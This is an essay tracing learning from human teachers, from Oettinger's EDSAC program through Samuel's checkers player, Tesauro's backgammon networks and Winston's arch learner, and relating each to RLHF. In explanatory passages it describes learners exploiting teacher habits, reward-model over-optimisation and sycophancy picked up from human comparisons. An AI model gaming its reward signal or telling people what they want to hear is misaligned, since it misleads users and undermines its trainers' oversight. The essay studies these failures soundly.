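# Programs That Learned from Human Teachers Before Deep Learning, and What RLHF Found Again

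## Teaching signals, teacher faults and how RLHF works

Learning from a human teacher is one of the oldest forms of machine learning. A person supplies examples, demonstrations, corrections, rewards or judgements, and a program changes its behaviour in response. Researchers built such programs from the early 1950s on, long before the deep neural networks behind today's language models. Human teachers contradict themselves, make mistakes and have habits that a program can learn instead of the task. The same problems arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which companies train language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs.

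One of the first programs to learn from a human teacher ran in 1951 and 1952 on the EDSAC (Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator) at the University of Cambridge. Anthony Oettinger wrote it during a year abroad between his undergraduate and doctoral studies at Harvard. The historian Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, describes how it worked. The program took in one number and returned another. The teacher then entered a third number to signal approval or disapproval, and over many repetitions these signals changed what the program returned for a given input. Nobody told the program what the task was. A teacher who wanted a 5 whenever the input was 3 could only disapprove of every other output and approve of the 5 when it appeared.

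Oettinger relied on chance to produce the desired response. Random fluctuations disturbed the internal states that determined which response an input would set off, so the program sometimes gave an answer it had not given before. Oettinger noted that this allowed the machine to make mistakes, but also made it possible to teach the machine something new. Some randomness is still needed for the same reason in reinforcement learning, where it is called exploration. The internal states also decayed slowly, so a habit needed ever stronger stimuli to set it off unless the teacher renewed it. This forgetting weakens the effect of a fallible teacher's mistaken approvals, but also that of the correct ones. Depending on the balance of these effects, the program's habits died away, hardened, or settled into a steady variety of responses. Some habits formed without a person training the program.

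In a letter of May 1952, Oettinger called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic" and wrote, "I had hoped for better results". His disappointment is understandable, because the program that learned from approval had learned only to link some numbers to other numbers. It had more freedom than his simpler program that "shopped", which remembered which simulated shop stocked which article but did only what its instructions specified.

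The idea of teaching a machine this way was slightly older. In 1948 Alan Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units, and gave some of them inputs for "pleasure" and "pain". Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996), found no mention of these machines among the other British pioneers of neuron-like computing. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, also seems never to have heard of them.

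People did read about Oettinger's program. Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London, discussed a program much like it in a 1953 textbook, apparently without crediting him. They compared this kind of learning to training a dog by reward and punishment, in which the learner never finds out what the trainer wants. They added that the trainer could be a human operator or a mathematical function. Mendon-Plasek reports their example of a program that at first put out random digits but could, with enough encouragement and punishment, come to put out π. A function can be the trainer in that case because π can be computed. For most of what people want from a learner, no such function exists, so a person has to judge.

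### Four teaching signals

Besides approval and disapproval, a teacher can give other kinds of signals, which vary in how much skill they require and how much information they carry.

A labelled example is a case together with its right answer or category. For example, a parent points at an animal and says "dog". In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the learner records the actions, as when a child watches someone tie a shoelace. Evaluative feedback is approval or disapproval of what the learner did, with no indication of what to do instead. A diner who sends back the soup without explanation gives the cook evaluative feedback. In a comparison, the teacher says which of two or more outputs is better, as a patient does when an optician asks which of two lenses is clearer.

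Suppose that eight actions are possible and one is right. A demonstration identifies the right action, while a single disapproval rules out one and leaves seven. But a demonstration requires a teacher who can do the task. Comparisons are useful largely because they don't require this. A patient at the optician's can say which lens is clearer without being able to write the prescription. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Programs before deep learning used all four signals. The best known of these programs is Arthur Samuel's checkers player, begun in the same years as Oettinger's program.

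### Error, inconsistency, habit and exploitation

Suppose the trainer of the Booths' dog wants it to sit when she says "sit". She sometimes gives it a treat when it lies down instead, and she always smiles just before she reaches for the treat.

Each treat for lying down is a teacher error, a signal that departs from the truth or, as here, from what the teacher wants. On other days she withholds the treat for lying down, so her teaching also shows teacher inconsistency. This means giving different signals for the same case, whether they come from one teacher at different times or from several teachers. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone. If she rewarded lying down every time, she would be consistent but still in error. If her husband used "sit" to mean "lie down", each of them would reward what they wanted, but the dog would get contradictory signals.

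Different teacher faults need different remedies. A learner that averages over many lessons can recover from occasional wrong rewards if the right ones outnumber them. Averaging doesn't correct an error that the teacher makes every time, because more lessons only reinforce it.

The smile is a teacher habit, a regularity in how she teaches that is not part of the task. It is harmless in itself and may even help, since the dog sees it before getting the treat. But if the dog runs through its whole repertoire of sitting, lying down and rolling over while watching her face, then holds whichever position makes her smile, it can collect plenty of treats without learning the word. This is exploitation, which means that the learner gains approval or a good score from a teacher habit or error without doing the task better. The term does not imply intention, in a dog or a program. A dog that keeps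 lying down because she sometimes rewards it by mistake is also exploiting her errors.

Someone who only counted treats could not tell the dog that watches its trainer's face from one that understands "sit". To find out, the trainer has to change something, such as covering her face or having a stranger give the command. Oettinger had seen a similar problem with his own program. He held that watching its behaviour from outside was not enough to judge it, because observation could refute a pattern someone thought they saw but could never prove one.

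### RLHF in three steps

RLHF relies on comparisons. It starts from a language model trained on a large body of text and then on sample answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard recipe, and the first version of ChatGPT followed it with slight differences in data collection.

First, paid workers called labellers compare two or more responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Often they also rate how strong the preference is. Some early work used an eight-grade scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie, but used only which response won for training. If both responses are wrong, the labeller picks the less bad one, and the learner can still learn from that choice.

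Second, developers fit a reward model, a predictor of these human judgements. It is usually a language model that they have altered to put out a single number, a score r, for a given response to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the year of Oettinger's paper:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

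If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose A with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, so a score on its own doesn't show whether a response is good or bad.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they compute a loss of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. When the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the second case leads to a larger adjustment of the two scores.

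The formula partly allows for inconsistent teachers. If labellers choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons of the same two responses, the best-fitting gap is about 1, and the 27 dissenting votes count as evidence that the responses are close in quality. The formula cannot represent why those 27 dissented, so careless clicking and a real division of taste lead to the same gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the formula as a local approximation whose merit is that it gives a simple loss. It also describes the reward model as a proxy and warns that the comparisons do not determine the model's scores for responses unlike those the labellers saw.

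Third, the developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for this last stage. No labeller has to read the responses at this point, which is what makes the method affordable and also what makes it risky. Wherever the reward model rates a response too highly, training pushes towards more of the same. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and the usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The training then maximises

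average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is a number that the developers choose. If the starting model would write a particular response once in 1,000 tries and the trained model writes it once in 10, the response has become 100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so if β is 0.1, the penalty for that response is 0.46, well below a score of 2. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, which is more than the score. The penalty limits how far a mistaken score can move the language model from its starting point, but it doesn't correct the score.

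Oettinger's teacher reacted to each response as it appeared and could change approach at any moment. In RLHF, the language model learns from a reward model's predictions of the teacher's judgments, and any errors and habits the reward model has absorbed persist until someone fits a new one. Developers do go back to the labellers between rounds, since comparisons work best on outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical contract for such data as running six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves, so the labellers' faults reach it without passing through a reward model.

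Human judgements now supply only part of the training signal. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward correct answers directly, much as the Booths' function would have done for π. Elsewhere, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are comparisons and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. Language models now make many of the comparisons, and they often write and apply the rubrics too. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. People still write the principles that some of these automated judges apply, and some developers send hard cases to people. Companies also still buy human comparisons, though the mix of human and automated feedback used to train the latest models is not public.

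Replacing human teachers with AI judges also changes which faults to expect. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI judges has little noise but a lot of bias. The switch therefore trades inconsistency for repeated errors, which averaging cannot remove. The rule seems to understate human bias, though. Lambert's own list of what human comparisons can pass on to a model includes a preference for long answers or certain formatting, too much weight on a response's opening words, and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

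## Samuel's checkers player

The rules of checkers settle who has won, so a program can learn the game without anyone judging its moves. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, first had his program learn this way, adjusting how it scored positions as it played against people and copies of itself. In the 1960s he turned to human teachers, training the program on recorded games by checkers masters, and it learned much faster. Each recorded move showed which of several possible moves a strong player preferred, so Samuel was in effect training on comparisons decades before companies began buying them from labellers.

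*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, dates the start of Samuel's work to 1949. His first program ran on an IBM 701 in 1952, and by 1955 he had a version that learned.

### Scores and look-ahead

No computer of the time could follow every possible game of checkers to its end. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead instead and gave a score to each position where it stopped. The score was a weighted sum:

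score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Samuel called this the scoring polynomial. Each f is a property of the board that a program can measure, which he called a parameter. For example, the parameter mobility is the number of squares a player could move to. Each w is a weight, or coefficient, that sets how much that property matters. Samuel supplied the list of parameters, and the program learned the weights.

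To choose a move, the program assumed that its opponent would always make the best reply. Suppose it has two moves. After move A, the opponent can choose between positions that score 6 and −2 for the program. After move B, the choices are 3 and 1. The opponent's best reply to A leads to −2 and its best reply to B leads to 1, so the program plays B. Working backwards like this is called minimax, and the 1 carried back to the current position is that position's backed-up score.

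A backed-up score is usually more reliable than a direct one. It rests on positions closer to the end of the game, after threatened captures have either happened or come to nothing. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, used this difference in reliability as a source of lessons. At each turn, the program saved the direct score of the position in front of it. At its next turn, it looked ahead from the new position and computed

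delta = backed-up score now − score saved one turn earlier

Suppose the saved score was 4, with +3 from mobility, +2 from control of the centre and −1 from a weak back row. One turn later, the backed-up score is 7, so delta is +3 and the saved score was too low. Mobility and the centre gain credit because they raised the score, and the back row loses some because it lowered it. If the backed-up score were 1, delta would be −3 and the credit changes would reverse. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term's contribution and the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations instead of changing them directly after each turn.

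After 8 to 10 hours of play, the program played better checkers than Samuel, who wrote it. This was a modest standard, since Samuel later described himself as "not a very good checker player". Fairly good amateurs called the 1959 program "tricky but beatable".

### The opponent's mistakes

Samuel found that the program was "frequently fooled by bad play" from its opponent. When the opponent blundered, the next position was better than the program's saved score had predicted. This made delta positive, and the terms that had favoured the earlier position gained credit for the opponent's mistake.

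His remedy was to change the correlation coefficients less when delta was positive than when it was negative. This makes sense because, if a score is meant to be the value of a position against good play, an opponent's blunder can only raise delta. A negative delta must have another cause, such as a bad score or a bad move by the program itself. The drawback is that the program also learns slowly when it really has underrated a position.

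The program improved quickly by learning from delta, then levelled off. Samuel later attributed this limit to the list of parameters, which people had written. The program became surprisingly good at the middle of the game but stayed weak in openings and endgames.

The opponent in this work was often a copy of the program rather than a teacher, so it played to win and did not judge the learner's moves. Its blunders still did the same damage as a teacher's errors, because they rewarded moves that did not deserve it. Samuel's rule works because he knew that these blunders would make the learner's moves look better than they were, not worse. People who judge language models can reject good answers as well as approve bad ones, so discounting approval alone would not protect a learner from their errors.

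### The term that Samuel fixed by hand

A more basic weakness of delta is that it compares two of the program's own scores. If the program gave every position the same score, delta would be zero at every turn and there would be nothing to correct, even though the scores would be useless for choosing moves.

Samuel therefore fixed the weight of one term by hand and let the program learn the weights of the others. This term was piece advantage, which compares the number of pieces on each side and counts kings for more. He pointed out that reversing its sign would produce a program that got better at losing. Without the term, the program might keep only terms that had nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so a score based on it would always match later scores.

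Samuel used piece advantage to tell the program which direction counted as better. If he had given it the wrong direction, the same learning procedure would have trained it to play worse just as effectively. A 2019 language-model experiment showed this kind of failure when the sign of its reward was reversed.

Even with the term fixed, the program could learn badly. The other weights could in principle cancel the term out, and long runs of self-play sometimes made the program worse. When that happened, Samuel had to reset its largest learned weight to zero, and the program began to improve again.

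Piece advantage is also only a stand-in for winning. Checkers players sometimes give up a piece for a better position, which they call a pitch, and a count of pieces makes a good pitch look like a blunder until its benefit appears. Samuel still had trouble with pitches eight years later. To save time, his later program dropped unpromising moves after a short look-ahead, and it sometimes dropped a good pitch because the recapture came just after the point where it stopped looking. He wanted to weigh pieces against position correctly, but the right balance depended so much on the details of each case that only a deeper search could find it.

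### Learning from the masters' games

Checkers experts helped Samuel with his list of parameters, but he wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the experts he consulted, though among the best players in the world, were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". Their moves showed that knowledge well enough, and books of master play contained a great many such moves.

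He had about 250,000 positions from such games punched on cards and copied to magnetic tape. Most of the games were draws. Where one side had won, he used only the winner's moves. The program went through each game from one side and then from the other. At each position it chose a move, compared it with the book move, and adjusted its scoring. It then made the book move, whatever it had chosen, so it always followed the game the masters had played. This needed little or no look-ahead, so the program got through 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in real games.

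The procedure treated the book move as the only correct move. Samuel knew that a position might have several good moves and that the book might be wrong. He still expected the scoring to improve if there were enough book moves, the books were usually right and each adjustment was the right size. Like any averaging, this corrects for scattered mistakes but not for a mistake that all the masters share.

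### The coefficient C

For the polynomial, Samuel tried several ways of turning book moves into weights. The most effective turned out to be one of the simplest. For each parameter, the program counted the rejected moves whose value on that parameter was lower than the book move's, and called the total L. It counted those with a higher value as H. The weight was

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

In a position with nine legal moves, where the parameter is mobility, the book move might leave the player with a mobility of 7 and the eight rejected moves with 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Five of these are lower than 7, so L is 5, and two are higher, so H is 2. The tie does not count. C is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43. On this evidence, mobility is a fairly good guide to what masters play.

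The counts accumulate across positions. If mobility is lower for one rejected move in the next position and higher for four, the totals become L = 6 and H = 6, and C drops to 0. A parameter that always scored the book move above the rejected moves would have a C of 1, and one that always scored it below them would have a C of −1. A negative weight is also useful, because the program can use it to recognize what masters avoid.

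The program learned from book moves that the back row matters more late in the game, and by how much, without a master having to explain this to Samuel. One parameter, GUARD, records whether a player controls his own back row while the opponent does not. Samuel divided the game into six phases by the number of pieces left and computed separate weights for each. GUARD had a weight of 0.36 in the second phase and 0.81 in the fifth. A weight of 0.81 means that about 90% of the rejected moves that differed from the book move on GUARD were worse on it.

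Samuel also found that many weak terms could outweigh a good one. L. W. Taylor, a checkers analyst, picked out the program's six worst moves in a set of games against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion. The program had used 15 terms in those games. With 20 terms it did no better on the six moves, but with only 10 it clearly improved on two of them. Samuel acknowledged that this was a poor test, because the six moves were chosen for being bad and so couldn't show which good moves the program would have missed with fewer terms.

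### Signature tables and the weight on the book move

A polynomial adds up its terms, so it cannot express that one parameter matters only in the presence of another. To address this, Samuel used signature tables, which developed from a scheme by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. This method sorts parameters into small groups and reduces each parameter to a few values, such as −1, 0 and +1. Each group has a table with an entry for every combination of values. Five parameters with three values each have 3⁵, or 243, combinations. In later versions, the outputs of the first tables were the inputs to a second layer of tables, and the outputs of the second were the inputs to a third, which gave the final score.

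The program filled these tables from the same book moves, but gave the master's choice more weight. It kept two running totals, A and D, for each combination in a table. For each rejected move, it added 1 to the D total of the combination that move produced. For the book move, it added n, the number of rejected moves, to the A total of that move's combination. The value of a combination was then C = (A − D)/(A + D).

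In the position with nine legal moves, the book move's combination gains 8 in A, and the combination for each of the other eight moves gains 1 in D. Suppose that a combination turns up once as a master's choice and four times as a rejected move, always with nine legal moves. Its C is (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.33, so it counts as good although masters rejected it four times out of five. C would fall to 0 if masters rejected the combination eight times for each time they chose it, which is the ratio expected if they picked among nine moves at random.

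Samuel explained that he used the extra weight to allow for teacher inconsistency, since a position can have several good moves and a different expert could well have picked one that this master passed over. A master's choice is good evidence for the chosen move but only weak evidence against each of the others.

### How well the program agreed with the masters

Samuel measured the results by applying the same formula to the program's overall score for each move. L was now the number of available moves that the program scored below the book move, and H was the number it scored equal or higher, so ties counted against the program. His best run gave figures for both methods on the same book moves.

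| Book moves analysed | C, signature tables | C, polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 5,446 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 106,477 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 183,877 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A C of 0.48 means that the program rated the book move above 74% of the alternatives, and the polynomial's 0.26 corresponds to 63%. The polynomial stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept learning from the same masters. The polynomial's performance was therefore limited by the polynomial itself rather than the teaching, and more lessons of the same kind would not have improved it.

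In a further test on 895 representative moves, after training on 173,989, the signature tables put the book move alone in first place 38% of the time. In another 26% of cases, exactly one other move scored as high or higher. Samuel added the two figures and took 64% as a reasonable estimate of how often the program would make an acceptable move without looking ahead, since positions often contain two equally good moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the 64% but describes it as agreement with the book move or a miss by one place. The count establishes no more than that, because some of the near misses were surely second good moves and others were mistakes, and agreement with the book can't distinguish them. With look-ahead, the program followed the book much more often.

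Samuel's program still could not beat the best players. Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game in person. The program used the polynomial in that match, so the result is weak evidence about how well the signature tables worked, but Samuel wrote in 1967 that his improved program also could not outplay masters.

Even after 100,000 book positions, some table entries were empty or rested on very few cases, because masters hardly ever reach the positions that would fill them. These gaps mattered because the look-ahead examines a huge number of positions that nobody would choose to play into, and a few unreliable scores among them can decide the move. Samuel found that play was somewhat erratic until the program had learned a fairly large amount, unless he filled the gaps with estimates from neighbouring entries. A reward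 model has the same weakness on responses unlike those the labellers compared.

### Book moves and reward models

A book move in a position with nine legal moves gives eight comparisons, one with each rejected move. Samuel put the typical number of moves at about six, so his 250,000 positions would have supplied well over a million comparisons. Both his method and RLHF use a person's choices to train a scoring function. What matters is which of two options scores higher, so the person doesn't have to rate how good each one is.

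A labeller compares two responses directly, whereas Samuel only had the move a master played and inferred that the master preferred it to all the others. The master may have thought hard about two of the others and never noticed the rest. If he missed a better move, Samuel's method still counted it as one he had rejected.

Fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula adjusts all its parts together, while Samuel set the weight of each parameter in his polynomial from a separate count. If two parameters measured nearly the same thing, each received its full weight and the program counted that thing twice, whereas a joint fit would tend to divide the weight between them. Samuel's count also ignored margins. A rejected move added 1 to H whether it had slightly more mobility than the book move or far more.

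Finally, game results in checkers can test the teacher's judgment. If the masters were wrong about a type of position, a program that did not follow them could in principle reveal the error by winning games from such positions. There is no comparable test of a labeller's preference between two condolence letters.

### Tesauro's comparison training

In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a neural network to play backgammon using comparisons between moves. His earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* gave two objections to that method. An expert would have to score a vast number of moves, including hopeless ones, because a network that never saw bad moves would give high scores to everything. Experts in many fields also do not think in absolute scores, a difficulty similar to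 Samuel's with experts who could not put their knowledge into words. Tesauro argued that the natural approach was to record the options an expert had while working and the one the expert chose.

His network took as input the two positions that resulted from two possible moves, and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. For each recorded choice, it learned to rate the expert's move above every alternative, and a backgammon position has about 20 alternatives.

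A network like this can give inconsistent answers, which scoring each position separately would prevent. It may rank position a above position b when a is on the left, but b above a when they change places. It may also rank a above b, b above c, and c above a, which leaves no best move. Tesauro removed both problems by building the network from two identical halves, each of which received only one position and reduced it to a single number. The two numbers entered the output with opposite signs, so swapping the positions exactly reversed the answer. The rankings could not be circular because they followed the order of these numbers. Although the network trained only on comparisons, each half became a scoring function for single positions.

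That is almost the design of a reward model. Tesauro seems to have arrived at it by addressing the needs of backgammon. His paper's seven references include neither Samuel nor Bradley and Terry.

The teacher was Tesauro himself, who had played both sides of 400 games and recorded his preferred moves. He trained separate networks for different stages of the game and tested each on 200 positions he had set aside. In the largest and hardest category, the network trained on comparisons agreed with his choice 65% of the time, up from 58% under the older scoring method. It had about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the old network. In the other four categories, gains were smaller or absent, and in one of them agreement fell from 56% to 54%.

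The combined system's share of wins against Gammontool, a commercial program, rose from 59% to 64%. Against Tesauro it rose from an estimated 35% to about 42%. Tesauro was most struck by the change in the system's worst moves. The old system made an atrocious blunder about once every two games, often one that nobody could explain. The new system blundered less often and less badly, and its mistakes were understandable. Tesauro thought that removing the noise in the old numerical scores might explain part of this improvement. If so, the same expert was a more reliable teacher when he supplied comparisons instead of scores. But the comparison networks also used a different description of the board, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of switching to comparisons.

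### When the experts agree and are wrong

Tesauro's program Neurogammon, which also learned from expert data, won all five of its games at the First Computer Olympiad in London. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) describes it as the first learning program to win a tournament. Tesauro then gave up the human teacher, the reverse of what Samuel had done. His next program, TD-Gammon, played against itself and learned by moving each prediction of the result towards the next one, much as Samuel's had done with delta. At the end of each game, the actual result corrected the last prediction, so TD-Gammon learned from winning and losing, where Samuel had used piece advantage as a substitute.

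Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that after 200,000 games a version of TD-Gammon with no built-in knowledge of strategy played about as well as Neurogammon. Versions given Neurogammon's hand-made features played far better. One of them lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

Self-play had often gone wrong in checkers. Tesauro thought it worked so well in backgammon partly because the dice force a program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Random fluctuations helped Oettinger's program in the same way as the dice.

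TD-Gammon also exposed a mistake that no amount of expert data would have corrected. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a checker to a valuable point where the opponent has a good chance of hitting it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two back checkers higher. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices, and splitting did better. This wasn't an independent test, since the program was evaluating its own preference, but a few top players tried the move in tournaments and did well with it. By 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play. A program trained on the earlier experts' games would have learned to slot, because those experts played these rolls so consistently.

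## Winston's arch program and its dependence on a careful teacher

Samuel's checkers program learned from the games of masters who were playing to win, but Patrick Winston, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program for a teacher who picks each example to make one point. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), a thesis supervised by Marvin Minsky, describes how the program learned concepts such as arch, house and arcade from drawings of toy blocks. A handful of drawings was enough if the teacher chose them well and labelled them correctly. The work became widely known through a version published in 1975. Murdock (1997) summarizes that version in *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* and gives its main claim as the effectiveness of "a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples".

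### A scene as a network

Winston's program compared drawings by first turning each one into a network, in which nodes stood for blocks and classes of block, and links stood for relations. In the network for a simple arch, the top block has a "supported by" link to each of two pillars, and one pillar has a "left of" link to the other. Each of the three blocks has an "a kind of" link to the class brick, and the classes brick and wedge each have an "a kind of" link to the more general class object.

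To compare two scenes, the program paired up their corresponding parts, copied what their networks had in common into a skeleton, and attached a note for each difference. Winston called the routine that did the pairing "hastily programmed, slow and stubborn".

### The arch lesson

The teacher first shows the program a brick resting on two upright bricks and labels it an arch. The program has nothing to compare this with, so the network describing the drawing becomes its first model of an arch. The model doesn't distinguish the features an arch needs from those this one happens to have. For all the program has learned, an arch might have to be made of bricks, or the top might not need to rest on anything.

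In the second drawing, the same top lies on the ground beside the pillars, and the teacher says this is not an arch. Winston called such a drawing a near miss, a negative example that differs from the learner's current concept in one important respect. Two "supported by" links have disappeared, one for each pillar, but the program treats them as one difference because they are of the same kind. Since nothing else has changed, the missing support must be the reason for the teacher's "no", so the program strengthens both links in its model to "must be supported by".

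In the third drawing, the top is back but the pillars touch, and the teacher again says it is not an arch. This time the drawing has a "touch" link that the model lacks, so the program adds a "must not touch" link between the model's pillars.

The fourth drawing has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher says it is an arch, so the difference cannot matter. The program replaces "brick" with "object", the class that covers both shapes, and from then on accepts either kind of top.

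Winston was still teaching this example at MIT 40 years later. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, recorded in 2010, he points out that the student learns "something definite from a single example" and does not need 10,000 trials.

Winston's program learns quickly because of the drawings the teacher chooses. A single cube is not an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program could learn almost nothing from the label. Samuel's program had this difficulty with rejected moves, which usually differed from the master's move on several parameters at once, and it needed many thousands of positions to work out which ones mattered. Two responses in an RLHF comparison are rarely a near miss either. They tend to differ in length, tone, layout and content at once, and the labeller's choice doesn't show which of these decided it.

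### How one wrong label rules out the right concept

Tom Mitchell, another computer scientist who worked on learning from examples in the 1970s, coined the term "version space" for the set of concepts consistent with all the examples so far. We can measure exactly what each drawing teaches by counting the concepts it rules out.

Suppose a drawing has only three features: whether the pillars support the top, whether they stand apart, and whether the top is a brick or a wedge. For each feature, a concept can require one of the two values or leave the feature open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible concepts. The first example of an arch rules out every concept that requires a value the example doesn't have. For each feature, the concept can now either require the example's value or leave the feature open, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 concepts remain.

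The table follows the arch lesson twice, once with correct labels and once with a mistake on the third drawing.

| Drawing | Correct label | Concepts left | Label from a careless teacher | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick on separate pillars | arch | 8 | arch | 8 |
| Top on the ground | not an arch | 4 | not an arch | 4 |
| Pillars touching | not an arch | 2 | arch | 2 |
| Wedge on separate pillars | arch | 1 | arch | 1 |

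With correct labels, each new drawing halves the version space until only the correct concept remains, which is a supported top of either shape on pillars that stand apart. The careless teacher's labels also leave exactly one concept, but it allows the pillars to touch. The wrong label ruled out the correct concept at the third drawing, and no later drawing can restore it.

The learner cannot detect this, because its final concept agrees with all four labels, just as it would after a faultless lesson. If the teacher later shows another drawing with touching pillars and labels it correctly, no concept will fit all the labels, and the version space will be empty. An empty version space shows that something has gone wrong, but not which label is wrong. The arch lesson is so short because every label is decisive, and for the same reason it cannot tolerate a wrong one. Samuel's counts could tolerate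 scattered mistakes, and later experiments measured how well other learners that average handle random label errors.

A learner can represent the version space by storing only its most specific and most general concepts, and stop when the two meet. Winston's program stored less. It worked with one model at a time and kept a record of the alternatives it had passed over, so bad teaching affected it somewhat differently.

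### Three kinds of bad teaching

Suppose first that the teacher shows Winston's program an arch with a wedge on top and mistakenly says that it is not an arch. The only difference from the model is the shape of the top, so the program concludes that the top must be a brick. The same kind of inference is correct in Winston's lesson on houses, where a house is a wedge on top of a brick. When the teacher presents a brick on top of a brick as a near miss, the program correctly learns that the roof must be a wedge. The drawings alone don't show whether the shape of the top matters. The program can learn that only from the teacher's label, which it takes as true.

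If the program later sees a correctly labelled arch with a wedge on top, that example contradicts its model. The program handles a contradiction by going back to an earlier point where it chose between explanations and trying another. This search can find the program's own mistakes, but it cannot fix the teacher's mistake here, because the mislabelled drawing differed from the model in only one way and so offered no other explanation to try.

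Next, suppose the labels are correct but a negative example has two faults, with the top lying on the ground and the pillars touching. Either fault alone would explain the "no". A learner with a version space would learn less from this drawing, which reduces the 8 concepts to 6 instead of 4. Winston's program ranked the differences by importance, acted on the first, and kept the others in reserve. A wrong choice left a false requirement in the model until a later example contradicted it. In later versions of the method, the program ignores a negative example if it can't determine which difference matters.

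Sometimes the program cannot detect the second difference. In *mega recitation 7 near misses arch learning*, a recorded class from the MIT course, the instructor imagines a learner that has only seen blue lamps. The teacher then shows it a red one that matches its model in every other way and calls it a near miss. The learner may now require lamps to be blue. This is correct if the teacher rejected the lamp for its colour. But if the lamp was rejected because it had no bulb, and the network has no link for bulbs, the learner will draw the same conclusion. A near miss therefore has to differ in one respect within the program's description, and the teacher has to know what that description contains.

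The order of the lessons also matters. The first drawing has to be an arch, since the program builds its model from it. After that, the same drawing can be a near miss or a confusing example, depending on what the program has already learned. For example, the teacher might show a wedge lying on the ground beside two pillars. If the program has already learned that the top can be a wedge, the only important difference is the missing support, and it learns, as the teacher intended, that the top must be supported. If every top so far has been a brick, there are two differences, and the program may wrongly add a rule that the top has to be a brick.

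This dependence on order is a weakness of Winston's procedure, but a program can learn from near misses without it. In a version space, each label rules out the same concepts whenever it arrives, so the four drawings leave the same concept in any order. Richard Young, Gordon Plotkin and R. F. Linz proved a similar result for their extension of Winston's program. According to *Concept Learning*, their short account of it, the outcome does not depend on the order of a given set of examples. They also showed that the program never has to back up if all the positive examples come before the negative ones. A program has to back up when a new positive example breaks a requirement it has added. Once it has seen all the positive examples, it can add only requirements that they all meet, so no later drawing can break them.

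### Was the careful teacher a fair assumption?

Young, Plotkin and Linz thus removed one of the demands on Winston's teacher but still required correct labels. Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985), in *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, compared their extension with six other learning programs and found that its techniques covered many of those used by the rest. The comparison assumed that some consistent set of rules would account for all the data. It explicitly excluded noisy and inconsistent data, referring readers to Mitchell and others for that topic. The review set out to expose faults in these programs, but it did not examine what happens when the teacher is wrong.

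Other critics of the arch program objected to its need for well-ordered examples. Children learn what houses and doorways are, though hardly anyone shows them examples in a planned sequence. They also learn words such as "window" and "truck" before they have much grasp of negation, so they cannot be learning "window" by being told "this is not a window." A teacher could often name what the thing is instead of giving a negative example. If a block structure is not quite a pedestal, calling it a pillar gives the learner a second concept, and the learner can then choose whichever fits better.

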